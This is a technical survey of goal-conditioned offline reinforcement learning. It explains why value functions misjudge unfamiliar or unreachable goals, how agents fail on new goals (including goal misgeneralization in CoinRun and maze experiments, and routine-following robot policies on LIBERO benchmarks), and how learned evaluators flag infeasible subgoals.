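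The strongest evidence that architecture matters comes from Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*. They trained simulated ants in a U-shaped maze on starts and goals at most 3 units apart, then tested them on pairs up to 6 units apart. All the agents used contrastive RL, which doesn't use bootstrapping. Networks with 4 layers reached only the easiest goal, 4 units away. Those with 16 layers had moderate success, and those with 64 sometimes reached the farthest goal. In a related maze, a 4-layer network gave high values to places close to the goal in a straight line but behind a wall, while a 64-layer network's values rose along the corridor to the goal.

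Depth does not always help. Ghugare and colleagues saw no benefit from adding layers to a transformer trained by imitation, and Wang and colleagues found little evidence of a benefit when they trained contrastive RL on OGBench's fixed datasets. Wang and colleagues' successful agents had collected their own data, and a better network also explores more widely. To separate this effect from better learning, they had one agent gather all the data and trained a deep and a shallow network on it. The deep network did much better when the data came from a deep agent. Both did poorly when the data came from a shallow agent, so depth could not make up for places missing from the data.

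Coverage matters more than the number or quality of recordings. Ten times more data of the same kind hardly improved Ghugare and colleagues' transformer. On the simplest cube task, success fell from 99% to 6% when Park and colleagues removed all the noise from an expert's movements. A flawless expert never strays from its usual routes, so its recordings contain few of the states that an imperfect agent will reach.

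## Why do value functions overrate some unfamiliar goals?

A value function may estimate that a goal is five steps away when the real route takes two hundred, or when no route exists. Such errors have several causes. Pessimistic methods such as CQL remove only some of these errors, because they were designed to correct a different one.

### Overrated actions and overrated goals

A network can overrate an untried action for a goal it has trained on. Suppose every recorded push towards g starts from the right side of a box. The data contain no pushes from above, so the network may overestimate Q(s, x, g) for such a push x, and the policy then selects it. The recorded pushes still have accurate values, and lowering x's value relative to theirs solves the problem.

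A network can also overrate the goal itself, which gives every action too high a value, including the recorded ones. CQL's penalty doesn't correct this error, because it only compares the highest-rated actions with the recorded one for the same state and goal. If all the values for goal g are 10 too high, the difference stays the same. The temporal-difference part of the loss changes only slightly. With γ = 0.99, the target rises by 9.9 and the estimate by 10, a mismatch of 0.1 per step. The strongest correction comes from examples in which the agent is already at the goal and the value should be 0, and bootstrapping has to carry that correction back one step at a time. A goal that never appears in training gets neither correction directly.

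A value function can also overrate goals because of its outputs before training, which are usually near 0. If the reward is −1 per step, 0 is the value of a goal already reached, so training has to lower the value of every other goal. For an infeasible goal, each round of updates replaces V with −1 + γV, which with γ = 0.99 gives −1, −1.99, −2.97 and so on. After 50 rounds, the infeasible goal has the same value as one 50 steps away, and getting within 5 of the correct value, −100, takes about 300 rounds. If the reward is instead 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, 0 is the value of a goal that can't be reached, so the network initially underrates reachable goals.

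### Which errors change behaviour

An error that is the same in every state does not affect how an agent pursues a given goal. Adding a constant c to all the values for a goal g changes every action's advantage from A to A − (1 − γ)c, where γ is the discount factor, so the actions keep their order. *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (Blier and Ollivier, 2021) relies on a similar property. It trains a network to estimate the agent's probability of reaching a goal divided by how often training draws that goal. The divisor is constant for any one goal, so the network still ranks states and actions correctly for that goal.

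The same output would mislead an agent that compares goals. If two goals are equally easy to reach but training samples one of them a tenth as often, the rarer goal scores ten times as high.

Ordinary values have the same weakness. Suppose a robot can fetch one of two boxes. The first is 20 steps away and has an accurate value of about −18. The second is behind a locked door and has a true value of −100, but the robot estimates it at −15. A robot that chooses the box with the higher estimate will try to fetch the second one and fail. A robot that gives up on any goal rated below −50 will also attempt it. The overrating would have made no difference if someone had ordered the robot to fetch the second box.

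Overrated goals affect some subgoal methods more than others. HIQL's upper policy learns from V(s′, g) − V(s, g), where s′ is a state some steps ahead of s and g is the final goal, so an error that is the same at both states cancels. Errors don't cancel this way in a planner that adds up the estimated distances between waypoints. Each waypoint is itself a goal, and overrating one makes every route through it look shorter than it is.

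Even when the goal is fixed, value errors that vary from state to state can change the chosen action, and smaller variations are enough when the goal is farther away.

### Values that leak through walls

Two places on opposite sides of a maze wall have almost the same coordinates. If the goal is 2 steps from one and 200 from the other, the true values are about −2 and −87. The network has to produce very different outputs for nearly identical inputs, but a plain network tends to produce similar ones.

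Kang, Kim and Oh found this error in GCIVL, which seemed to overrate goals on the other side of a maze wall. They reduced the error by giving GCIVL the distance-based network from QRL. The data covered the maze, including the goals, so this result concerns pairs of start and goal that GCIVL had learned poorly.

QRL's training objective has a different problem. It replaces temporal-difference learning with a constrained optimization, and it performs poorly when a robot arm has to handle objects. QRL succeeded on 5% of single-cube tasks, compared with 53% for GCIVL. In a scene with drawers, windows and locks, QRL succeeded on 5% of tasks and GCIVL on 42%. QRL also failed at manipulation with a plain network, and GCIVL did not collapse when given QRL's network, so the researchers attribute the failure to the objective.

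Their remedy, latent-aligned value learning (LAVL), therefore keeps GCIVL's objective and combines it with their own distance-based network and HIQL's two-level policy. It also penalizes sudden changes in value between consecutive states:

max( 0, (V(s, g) − V(s′, g))² − δ² ), with δ = 1 + (1 − γ) · |average V|

In a maze where the agent can undo any step with one more step, the true value never changes by more than 1 per step, so the penalty applies only to errors. In the building with the key, the penalty would also apply to correct values. Picking up the key makes a nearby goal without the key infeasible, so the true value falls by almost 100 in a single step. Smoothing out that drop would overrate the goal after the pickup, underrate it before, or both.

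LAVL had the best score on 20 of 22 OGBench datasets. Its average success fell from 94% in medium mazes to 85% in giant ones, while HIQL's fell from 87% to 21%. The count of 20 depends on which scores are used for CGCIVL, a rival method that adds conservative value estimates to a two-level policy. Kang, Kim and Oh reran CGCIVL without two options that its official scores relied on, one of which supplies features such as the agent's true coordinates. LAVL leads on 17 datasets when CGCIVL's official scores are used instead.

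The next table shows the separate effects of the value network and the penalty in giant mazes with short trajectories. HIQL uses a plain value network.

| Agent | HIQL (%) | HIQL with penalty (%) | LAVL without penalty (%) | LAVL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 0 | 4 | 28 | 91 |
| Ant | 2 | 2 | 68 | 78 |
| Humanoid | 3 | 3 | 80 | 77 |

For the ant and the humanoid, nearly all of the gain came from the new value network. For the point, the smoothing penalty contributed more, but only in combination with the new network, because smoothing does little for a function whose high values are in the wrong places.

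The leak also occurs in methods other than GCIVL. Contrastive RL (CRL) leaked when it compared embeddings by a dot product. When it used a distance instead, the leak mostly disappeared, but irregular ripples remained throughout the maze. Two other methods leaked with a plain network and gave much more accurate values with LAVL's network.

### Training data that show only successes

When recorded actions are relabeled with later states as their goals, every action appears to lead to success, so the data contain no failures. Chebotar, Hausman and colleagues (2021) faced this problem in *Actionable Models*, where they trained robot arms to reproduce goal images, with a reward of 1 for success. Without discounting, a network that outputs 1 for every state, action and goal fits such data perfectly. Q-learning on relabeled data alone learned none of their simulated tasks. On real robots, its success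 rate was 0%, despite more than 800,000 recorded episodes.

One possible fix is to pair each trajectory with a random goal from the dataset and label the pair a failure. A model trained this way learned only the simplest of four simulated tasks, and did worse on it than imitation. Chebotar and colleagues explain that a random goal image often shows a different scene, so rejecting it teaches the network little about which actions work. An agent that acts in the environment gets more useful failures because it sometimes tries for a goal and misses. The failure label can also be wrong, since the robot might have reached that goal if it had tried.

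*Actionable Models* therefore creates artificial failures by changing the action rather than the goal. For a recorded state s and goal g, the method samples another action x with probability proportional to exp Q(s, x, g) and trains that action's value towards 0. This mostly picks actions that the network currently rates highly, which are the most harmful to overrate. The method assumes that a robot that departs from the recorded action will not reach the goal, unless another recording shows it doing so.

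On their own, the artificial failures correct overrated actions, much as CQL does. To correct overrated goals, the method adds a second technique called goal chaining. It also pairs a trajectory with a random goal, but it assigns the last step the network's current value for that goal instead of marking it as a failure. If another trajectory leads from that step to the goal, the step's high value passes back through the first trajectory. Otherwise, the artificial failures gradually lower the value. Real robots succeeded at placing objects in containers 66% of the time with goal chaining and 8% without it.

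All of these goals were reachable, because the researchers arranged the objects, photographed the result and then moved the objects away. The tests therefore don't show how the network rates an impossible goal. The policy also handled some objects absent from training, such as a towel and a rubber cord, but Chebotar and colleagues present these only as examples.

### False shortcuts

Rare value-function errors can do a lot of damage when a planner searches for the route that looks best. *Search on the Replay Buffer* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2019) builds a graph whose nodes are recorded states. It joins two states with an edge if the value function rates them as close, then uses a shortest-path algorithm to find a chain of waypoints for the policy to follow.

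A graph of 1,000 states has 999,000 ordered pairs, many of which never occurred in training. If the network wrongly rates one distant pair in ten thousand as close, the graph contains about a hundred false shortcuts, which Eysenbach and colleagues call wormholes. The search will tend to use them because a route through one looks shorter than any real route. Deleting edges with long predicted distances does not remove wormholes, because the network predicts a short distance for them.

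To get better distances, the method does not discount rewards. An unreachable goal then has a true value of minus infinity, which an ordinary network cannot output, so the network instead predicts probabilities for distances of 0, 1, 2 and so on, with a last bin for everything beyond the limit. The training target for a state is the next state's prediction moved up by one bin, so the probability for an unreachable goal ends up in the last bin. With an ordinary value network in place of the bins, the method did worse than random actions.

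The researchers also trained an ensemble of networks. Different networks are unlikely to produce the same wormhole, so combining their distance estimates removes many of these errors. The ensemble raised success by 10–20% for goals at least 10 steps away, and using the average distance worked about as well as using the largest.

In one of their tests, the goals really were new. They trained the agent in 100 simulated houses and tested it in 22 others, giving it 1,000 random observations from each test house to use as waypoints. With search, the agent reached almost 80% of goals 10 steps away and 40% of those 20 steps away. Without search, the same policy reached fewer than 20% of goals at 10 steps and almost none at 20. The estimated distances must have been roughly right in the new houses, at least over short stretches.

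### Peaks that trap the agent

Bagatella and Martius (2023), in *Goal-conditioned Offline Planning from Curious Exploration*, studied local optima in value functions, an error that affects behaviour even when the goal is fixed. A state is a local optimum if its value is higher than that of every other state the agent can reach in one step, but lower than that of some state elsewhere. An agent that always moves to the neighbouring state with the highest value gets stuck at a local optimum. In a large maze, their agent got stuck in a corner.

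Correct values have no local optima away from the goal, meaning no state there has a higher value than all its neighbours. With a reward of 1 at the goal and discounting, a state's value is γ times the average value of the states that follow the best action. If the goal is reachable, at least one of those states must therefore have a higher value than the current one. If the goal is unreachable, the state's value is 0 and no neighbour can be lower. A local optimum away from the goal is therefore always an estimation error. It can arise when a value function wrongly extends high values through a wall, because the spot closest to the goal in a straight line then has a higher value than everything around it.

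To see how much these errors matter, the researchers collected 200,000 steps of exploration in each of four environments, about two hours of real-time interaction. They trained 30 value networks per environment and used a planner that looked 15 steps ahead with a learned model. In most environments, attempts that avoided local optima were more likely to succeed, though the link was weak in a pushing task that needs only short plans. The researchers detected local optima by sampling, so the counts are noisy.

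Planning several steps ahead partly solves this problem, because the planner can get past a peak narrower than its horizon. For wider peaks, Bagatella and Martius replaced each distant estimate with a combination of short-range estimates along a graph of recorded states. This considerably improved success in the large maze and in a task that requires pressing buttons in order. The method works only if the short-range estimates are sound, so a wormhole could still make it fail. Bagatella and Martius did not withhold any goals from training, and this study too concerns poorly learned values.

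### Luck that looks like skill

Blier and Ollivier construct an extreme case of optimism in random environments. They add an action to an ordinary environment that sends the agent to a random state and freezes it there for the rest of the episode. With 100 states, the action has a 1% chance of reaching any particular goal. But because the agent never moves again, relabeling with a later state always picks the state where it landed as the goal, so the action appears to succeed every time in the relabeled data.

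Relabeled Q-learning provably overrates this action for every goal and every state in which the agent can still move. In both theory and experiment, the agent learned to choose it every time. Overrating the action makes V overrate the goals too, because V takes the value of the action with the highest estimated value.

Blier and Ollivier also proved that relabeling introduces no such bias in a deterministic environment where every goal is reachable from every state. The building with the key is deterministic, but not every goal there can be reached from every state. The theorem is about the average training update, so it doesn't establish what a network outputs for goals missing from the data.

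*USHER* (2022) corrects the bias with importance sampling, which reweights relabeled examples to offset how relabeling selected them. This raised success rates in a range of random environments.

Even without relabeling, expectile learning can attribute lucky outcomes to good actions, which is why GCIVL's values are too high in random environments. Park and colleagues note that many offline methods assume a deterministic environment, either to treat values as distances or to use subgoals, and are too optimistic when that assumption fails.

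Zhu and Zhang (2023), in *Provably Efficient Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, handle randomness by first learning a model of how the environment responds to actions. They prove that a modified version of GoFAR then approaches the best policy as the data grow. The proof requires the ratio

(how often a near-optimal policy produces s, a and g) / (how often the data contain s, a and g)

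to stay below some limit for every combination. For a withheld goal the denominator is 0, so the guarantee does not apply.

### Reachable goals that look hopeless

Value functions also underrate some goals. Without relabeling, an agent may never see a reward. If the reward is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, every value then stays near 0, and the values do not distinguish an easy goal from an impossible one. According to Blier and Ollivier, in a noisy environment with n dimensions, the chance of ending within a distance ε of a given goal shrinks in proportion to εⁿ. With six dimensions and ε at a tenth of the range, that chance is on the order of one in a million. In their experiment, a method without relabeling stopped learning at six dimensions.

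Missing trajectories have a similar effect. Suppose two rooms are joined by an open doorway that no recorded trajectory crosses. If training pairs a state in one room with a random goal in the other, no recorded step reaches the goal, so bootstrapping lowers the value towards −100, as it should for an infeasible goal. The data would look the same if a wall blocked the doorway. A network that spreads values between nearby places will correctly raise the goal's value if the doorway is open, but will overrate the goal if there is a wall. Preventing this spread can therefore make an agent underrate routes that exist but that nobody recorded.

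*Actionable Models* assumes that a departure from recorded behaviour always fails, so it also underrates any goal that the robot could reach by a new route.

### How researchers have measured the errors

*Goal-conditioned Offline Reinforcement Learning through State Space Partitioning* (Wang, Jin and Montana, 2023) measured overestimation directly in two 16-by-16 grid worlds by subtracting the average discounted return of simulated trajectories from the learned value. It then repeated the measurement for a second value function, which estimates only how soon the agent will enter the next region of slightly higher value. The second function's errors were smaller on average and varied less, which fits the view that long-range estimates are less reliable. The simulated trajectories came from an imitation policy that stood in for the one that had collected the data, so some of the measured error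 may reflect differences between the two policies.

Bagatella and Martius plotted learned values along expert routes to three goals in a maze where they could calculate the true values. The learned values had large false peaks, and the graph-based estimates followed the true values more closely.

Other measurements check only whether the estimates are in the right order. Eysenbach and colleagues tested whether their policy succeeded more often at goals that the network rated as close. On a standard measure of this agreement, their distances scored 22% higher than those of an earlier graph-search method, which explains why their method planned better routes even though the two methods' policies were of similar quality.

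Kang, Kim and Oh scored value functions by the fraction of state pairs on an expert's route in which the later state had the higher value. For example, a route with the values −3, −2, −2.5 and 0 has six pairs, five in the right order, so it scores 0.83. Random values score about 0.5. As γ approached 1, which long mazes require, the scores of plain networks sometimes fell almost to 0.5, while the score of LAVL's network stayed high. A high score is necessary but not sufficient for good behaviour, because the score leaves out every state off the route, including those behind a wall.

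None of these measurements used goals withheld from training. Success rates on withheld goals cannot show whether the values are too high, because an agent that is given its goal acts the same way if it overrates that goal by the same amount in every state. Researchers would have to withhold a region of goals from training, record V(s, g) for goals in that region, and compare those values with the returns the same policy gets.

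## What does an agent do when it mishandles a goal?

A success rate shows how often an agent reaches its goal, but not what it does when it misses. For example, a walking robot trained on goals in the western half of a hall might be given a goal in the north-east corner. It might wander in circles, repeat the walk to the exit that makes up most of its training data, go to some other place it knows, or head east and stop halfway. All four behaviors score 0%, although a robot that walks efficiently to the wrong place has a skill that the wandering robot lacks, and applies it to the wrong goal.

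| Pattern | What the robot does | Observation that identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Erratic motion | Wanders or gets stuck | From several nearby starts, no single destination explains the paths |
| Habitual routine | Makes its usual movements | A different goal leaves the movements unchanged, and so does moving the object they were meant for |
| Travel to a different, familiar goal | Goes around the furniture to a spot it knows | From new starts and around new obstacles, it still ends at the same wrong spot |
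| Stopping short | Heads the right way, then halts at the edge of the region it trained on | Moving the goal sideways moves the stopping point too |

One attempt is rarely enough to tell these patterns apart. A robot that walks to the exit may be aiming for it or just repeating its usual steps.

### Aimless and competent failure

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a test that separates aimless movement from competent movement. It compares two explanations of a recorded path τ. In the first, an agent is heading for some destination R, with occasional random moves. In the second, a simple rule d picks each move from what lies directly ahead, such as a wall or an empty square. The test averages over all destinations and all rules:

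p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · p(R)

p_rule(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · p(d)

A path counts as goal-directed if the first number is larger. Langosco and colleagues tested this on artificial paths in a 20-by-20 grid. After the goal had moved, paths that led straight to its old location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. Paths that wandered randomly until they crossed a memorized route had a probability of 0.07. Correct paths also scored 0.9999, so one still has to check where a path ends. The calculation becomes impractical in large environments. It may also count a habit as a goal, since a robot that always walks east looks as if it is aiming for the east wall.

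The same agent can lose its competence in one situation and competently pursue the wrong goal in another. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an unknown order, often alongside a partner that knew the order. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they swapped the partner for one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it past obstacles and collected repeated penalties, even though its inputs included its past rewards. This competent failure earned less than doing nothing or moving at random, which would usually have earned 0 or 1.

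An agent trained in a single layout may fail without pursuing any goal when the layout changes. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent trained on a grid with the goal always in the top right corner and lava always in the same place. When the goal or the lava moved, the agent got stuck. This isn't goal misgeneralization by Shah and colleagues' definition, because a stuck agent shows no competence, although the paper presents it as such. Langosco and colleagues suggest that an agent needs varied training to learn skills that still work when the environment changes, and that it otherwise tends to memorize sequences of actions.

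### Goal misgeneralization

Shah and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralization for a failure in which an agent can reach the intended goal but behaves as if it were pursuing another one. The best-known case is Langosco and colleagues' experiment with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They trained the agent on 100,000 generated levels, always with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. When they then placed the coin at random, the agent still skilfully reached the right-hand end but often missed the coin.

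The agent in CoinRun is not strictly goal-conditioned, because it sees the coin in the image of its state and receives no separate goal input. The network still has a similar task, since it must choose actions based on the goal's position.

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment and showed that a success rate can be misleading. The trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, but a crude program that only ever moved or jumped to the right collected it in 55.50%, by running into it. In one level, the trained agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in plain view behind it. The paper promotes a proprietary remedy, but this comparison doesn't depend on it.

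The agent might have been aiming for the wall or simply moving right. To find out, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going, so it had learned to move right rather than to reach the wall. Its value network, however, estimated the highest value just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to the estimate. The policy therefore moved away from the states that its own value network rated highest.

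Langosco and colleagues' maze experiment is a clearer example of an agent travelling to a familiar goal. A mouse was trained in many mazes, always with cheese in the top right corner. When the cheese was put elsewhere in new mazes, the mouse still found its way to the empty corner. It could not have done this by repeating a fixed series of movements, because the mazes were new.

In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Neither choice is clearly wrong, because the training data fit both "reach something yellow" and "reach a line".

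The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the coin example to explain the problem. Researchers have also studied how much variety in training prevents it. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels helped greatly. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) found that the necessary share depends on the task. In three grid worlds, they varied the share of training levels in which the intended goal and the wrong one called for different behaviour. With ordinary training, such levels had to make up about 1% of the total in one world and about 10% in the other two.

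In theory, a small share of training levels with the cheese outside the corner may not be enough to teach the mouse to go to the cheese. Suppose reaching the cheese is worth 1 and it lies outside the corner in 1% of levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner then loses at most 0.01 in average return. If training stops within 0.01 of the best possible average return, it can end with this policy.

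Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents more often on levels with high regret, meaning the best possible return minus the return the agent gets. In a maze where a mouse should find cheese, a mouse that always goes to the corner has high regret on the levels where the cheese is elsewhere. Training more on those levels prevented this failure when only 1% of the original levels had the cheese away from the corner. The method is less reliable when the best possible return is unknown. In a task with keys and chests, one version estimated that return from the agent's own attempts and did worse than ordinary training.

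Other research asks which wrong goal an agent will pursue. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach one coloured shape, or first one and then another. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. To test whether the choices were consistent, they gave each object a score and predicted

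P(A rather than B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

If A scores 2 points higher than B, for example, the formula predicts that the agent will choose A 88% of the time. With scores fitted to other pairs, the formula correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73% of cases, so the choices were far from erratic. Shape generally mattered more than colour, the reverse of the yellow gem result, so neither feature always has the stronger influence. Goals from the first stage of training also continued to influence choices after the second stage.

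### Robots that repeat a familiar task

Vision-language-action models are large networks that control a robot using camera images and a goal given as a written instruction. Researchers often test them on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks such as putting a bottle in a basket. The test tasks differ from the training tasks only in slight shifts of the objects' positions, so a model can score well by repeating what it learned for each scene.

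*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) made larger changes. It tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, which it reports succeed on over 90% of the standard tasks, although other studies put OpenVLA's average at 76.5%. Moving the objects or changing the task cut success to almost zero. The main exception was π0.5, which still succeeded 38% of the time in one group of tasks when objects were moved. OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once an object was more than 0.2 units from its usual place, and π0.5 failed beyond about 0.4.

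The robots' movements suggest a routine. When the salad dressing was missing, the arm closed on empty air where the bottle usually stood. When a can of soup was there instead, the arm picked up the soup. The arm also made nearly the same movements when the instruction was a string of random letters. This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a meaningless instruction has no correct response and the scene already indicated the usual task.

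*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models with seven kinds of change: camera position, the arm's starting pose, wording of the instruction, lighting, background, image noise and object layout. The success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, fell from 97.1% to 59.7% with a moved camera and to 37.2% with a new starting pose, but only to 81.5% with a reworded instruction.

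Fei and colleagues removed the instruction altogether to test whether robustness to rewording reflected a good grasp of language. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate hardly changed in the group of tasks that involve fetching different objects. They report a large drop only on long tasks.

In the fetching tasks, the models used camera images to guide their movements rather than replaying them blindly, even when the instruction had almost no influence. With all cameras blacked out, success fell to nearly zero. With only the main camera blacked out, three models still succeeded 43–67% of the time by using the camera on the robot's wrist.

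### Is the new goal or the new scene to blame?

These benchmarks also change the scene, so an agent can fail them without misunderstanding the goal. Most of the changes in LIBERO-Plus leave the goal as it was, so a failure when the camera is moved shows fragile vision or control. LIBERO-PRO's task changes often add new objects along with the new goal. Even in CoinRun, moving the goal changes the picture the agent sees.

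Fei and colleagues' goal-replacement test avoids most of this problem by keeping the scene the same and asking for a different object in it, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. The success rate fell almost to zero. Difficulty grasping the new object doesn't explain the failures they show, because the arm didn't try to pick it up. When the instruction asked for butter, for example, the arm put the alphabet soup in the basket as usual.

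This test rules out erratic motion and stopping short, but it can't distinguish a habitual routine from movement toward a familiar goal. To tell them apart, researchers would have to name a new object and also move the old one. An arm that followed the old object to its new position would be aiming for it, while one that reached for the spot where the object used to be would be repeating a routine.

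### Newer models and what their scores measure

Newer models do much better on LIBERO-Plus. The table gives success rates in percent. The last row comes from *ΔWAM* (2026), and the rest come from *DINO-WAM* (Soleymanzadeh, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Both DINO-WAM and ΔWAM are world-action models, which learn to predict future observations as well as actions. DINO-WAM is a different system from the planner DINO-WM.

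| Model | Standard LIBERO | New camera position | New arm pose | Reworded instruction | New layout | LIBERO-Plus overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 94.1 | 13.8 | 6.0 | 58.8 | 68.9 | 53.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 56.4 | 31.9 | 79.4 | 74.4 | 69.6 |
| DINO-WAM | 97.6 | 87.3 | 36.3 | 79.2 | 77.6 | 74.4 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 72.2 | 76.8 | 85.1 | 89.6 | 84.7 |
| ΔWAM | 98.2 | | 96.2 | 91.2 | | 87.8 |

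The four models in the upper rows differ by only 3.5 points on standard LIBERO but by 31 points on LIBERO-Plus. ΔWAM almost eliminates the problem with new arm poses, but large scene rearrangements remain difficult for it.

These scores don't show whether the newer models follow a changed goal. The reworded instructions in LIBERO-Plus still describe the original task, so a model that ignores them can score well. These later scores don't include the goal-replacement test, which is separate from the benchmark.

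In LIBERO's "Object" group, each scene goes with one task. In its "Goal" group, the same scene serves ten different tasks, so a model has to use the instruction to pick the right one. A version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on all the groups succeeded on 98.5% of reworded Object tasks but only 47.6% of reworded Goal tasks. Fei and colleagues then trained it on over 20,000 more varied recordings, including some with reworded instructions. This helped much more with new camera positions, where success rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, than with reworded Goal tasks, where it rose only to 55.1%.

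### What decides between the patterns

An agent is most likely to fall into a routine that ignores the goal when the state alone predicts the right action. If every training scene comes with only one instruction, the instruction adds no information about the action beyond what the scene provides, which Zhou, Dong and Kao write as I(A; G | S) = 0. A network that ignores the instruction can then fit the data as well as one that follows it, so training does not favor the network that follows it.

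If the training data contains even a few conflicting examples, a policy can lower its loss somewhat by using the goal. Suppose a scene contains two objects, and the instruction determines whether the arm should go left or right. A policy that ignores the instruction does best by predicting each direction as often as it occurs. The table shows the lowest average imitation loss, −log π(a | s, g), that such a policy can reach for this choice; a policy that follows the instruction can reach 0.

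| Share of recordings that go right | Lowest loss when ignoring the instruction |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 1% | 0.06 |
| 10% | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.69 |

At 1%, ignoring the instruction hurts performance so little that training may not correct it. A mouse can keep going to the corner for the same reason if the cheese is almost always there during training.

Variety in the states affects how competently an agent fails. With one fixed layout and one fixed goal, an agent can memorize its moves, and it may get stuck when something changes. With many layouts but one fixed goal, as in the cheese mazes, it has to learn to navigate, so when it fails, it travels competently to the wrong place. When both vary, the agent also has to use the goal, but it can still lose sensitivity to it, as Zhou, Dong and Kao found when they trained policies mostly on distant goals.

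What the agent does also depends on how it encodes the goal. Suppose an agent has trained on goals with both coordinates between 0 and 10, and it receives the goal (20, 6). If the encoder's output levels off separately for each coordinate, the agent treats this goal like (10, 6) and stops at the edge of the known region. For the goal (20, 2), it would stop at (10, 2). If the encoder instead gives every unfamiliar goal the same average embedding, the agent may go to the same familiar place each time, perhaps near (5, 5). If the goal is an image, the agent may respond to only one feature, such as colour or shape.

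Stopping short has the least direct evidence of the four patterns. The closest case is the point task, where CQL+HER's trajectories stayed in the upper half of the plane after training on clean data. But an agent can stay in the trained half without heading for the goal and halting at the boundary, and the success rates don't show which happened.

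## Can an agent tell that a goal is unfamiliar or unreachable?

An agent that recognized an unreachable goal could ask for a different one instead of trying until time runs out. Researchers have tried two kinds of warning, which can conflict: one measures how closely a goal resembles the training data, and the other estimates whether the agent can reach the goal from its current state.

A robot that rejects unfamiliar goals can still attempt impossible ones, and it can refuse goals that are easy to reach. In the building with the key, suppose the robot has just picked up the key, and its goal is a picture of itself on the same spot without the key. The recordings contain many such pictures, so the robot would accept the goal, but it can't put the key down. Suppose instead that the robot is in the right room, at the edge of the area that the recordings cover, and the goal is two steps further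 into the far corner. The robot would refuse this goal because no recording shows that place, even though it only has to keep walking to get there.

### Learning that a goal is out of reach

Zhao and colleagues used a network called an evaluator to estimate how many steps the agent's current policy needs to reach a goal. A planner can then discard any generated subgoal that the evaluator rates as out of reach.

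Ordinary relabeling can't train such a network, however many recordings there are, because it pairs states only with goals the agent went on to reach. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Strict Subgoal Execution*, likewise report that relabeling often fails to correct infeasible subgoals. Their agent instead learns from its own failures, which an offline learner can't do. When the agent fails to complete a stretch of its planned route, it penalizes that stretch in later planning.

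Zhao and colleagues' evaluator learns from recorded steps with the update

D(s, g) ← 1 + D(s′, g)

where D is the number of steps to the goal. D(s′, g) counts as 0 if s′ satisfies the goal, and as infinity if the episode ends at s′ without reaching it. For a feasible goal, the 0 passes back along the route, as in ordinary temporal-difference learning. An infeasible goal has no 0 anywhere. If the network starts with an estimate of 4 in every state, the first round of updates gives 5, the next gives 6, and the estimate keeps growing. Nobody has to label the infeasible goals, as long as they appear in training.

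A network can't output infinity, so the evaluator outputs a probability for each number of steps to the goal, as the network in Eysenbach and colleagues' graph search does. It has 16 bins, the last of which covers 16 or more steps. Ideally, an infeasible goal ends up in the last bin within 15 rounds of updates, far fewer than the roughly 300 that a discounted value can need.

The planner applies a time limit τ by adding up the first τ bins. If the first five sum to 0.7, the policy has an estimated 70% chance of reaching the goal within five steps. However, a goal 40 steps away falls in the last bin along with unreachable goals. This matters less for intermediate goals, which should be close, than for the final goal.

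In training, 50% of goals come from the same episode, 25% from other episodes and 25% from the generator. Some of these goals are infeasible. Goals from other episodes include real states that the agent can no longer reach (class G.2), and generated goals include states that cannot exist (G.1).

### What happened when planners rejected infeasible goals

Zhao and colleagues tested the evaluator in their sword-and-shield world, on a 12-by-12 grid with deadly lava. They trained each agent for 1.5 million steps on 50 layouts with a lava density of 0.4, and repeated every experiment with 20 random seeds. The test used 80 new layouts, 20 at each of four densities from 0.25 to 0.55, so half of them had less lava than the training layouts. But the starting conditions were harder, because the agent always started far from the monster with neither item, whereas in training it could start almost anywhere.

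One of the planners, Skipper, connects generated states into a graph and searches for the best route. It already estimated which states it could reach. Adding the evaluator greatly reduced the errors in these estimates for both classes of infeasible goal, and also reduced them for distant feasible goals. Skipper then chose infeasible subgoals less often and succeeded more often in the new layouts.

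Only about 8% of the generator's proposals were infeasible, but a plan that combines several proposals can be much more likely to include an infeasible one. LEAP, the second planner, builds a single chain of up to three subgoals. If it picked proposals at random, 1 − 0.92³, or about 22%, of its three-subgoal chains would contain an infeasible one. The true share may be higher, because LEAP searches for chains that look short, and an infeasible state can make a chain look shorter. LEAP failed so often on the 12-by-12 grid that the researchers tested it on an 8-by-8 grid instead, where the evaluator again reduced infeasible plans and improved success.

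The best training mix depended on the world and the planner. In the sword-and-shield world, Skipper did best when half of its training goals came from other episodes, which is consistent with the many G.2 goals there. In a simpler world where the agent starts with both items, G.2 goals can't occur, and a mix with half generated goals worked best. LEAP did best with the same mix even in the sword-and-shield world, probably because it gave the most accurate distances to feasible goals. The 50/25/25 mix is a compromise for designers who don't know which kind of infeasible goal to expect.

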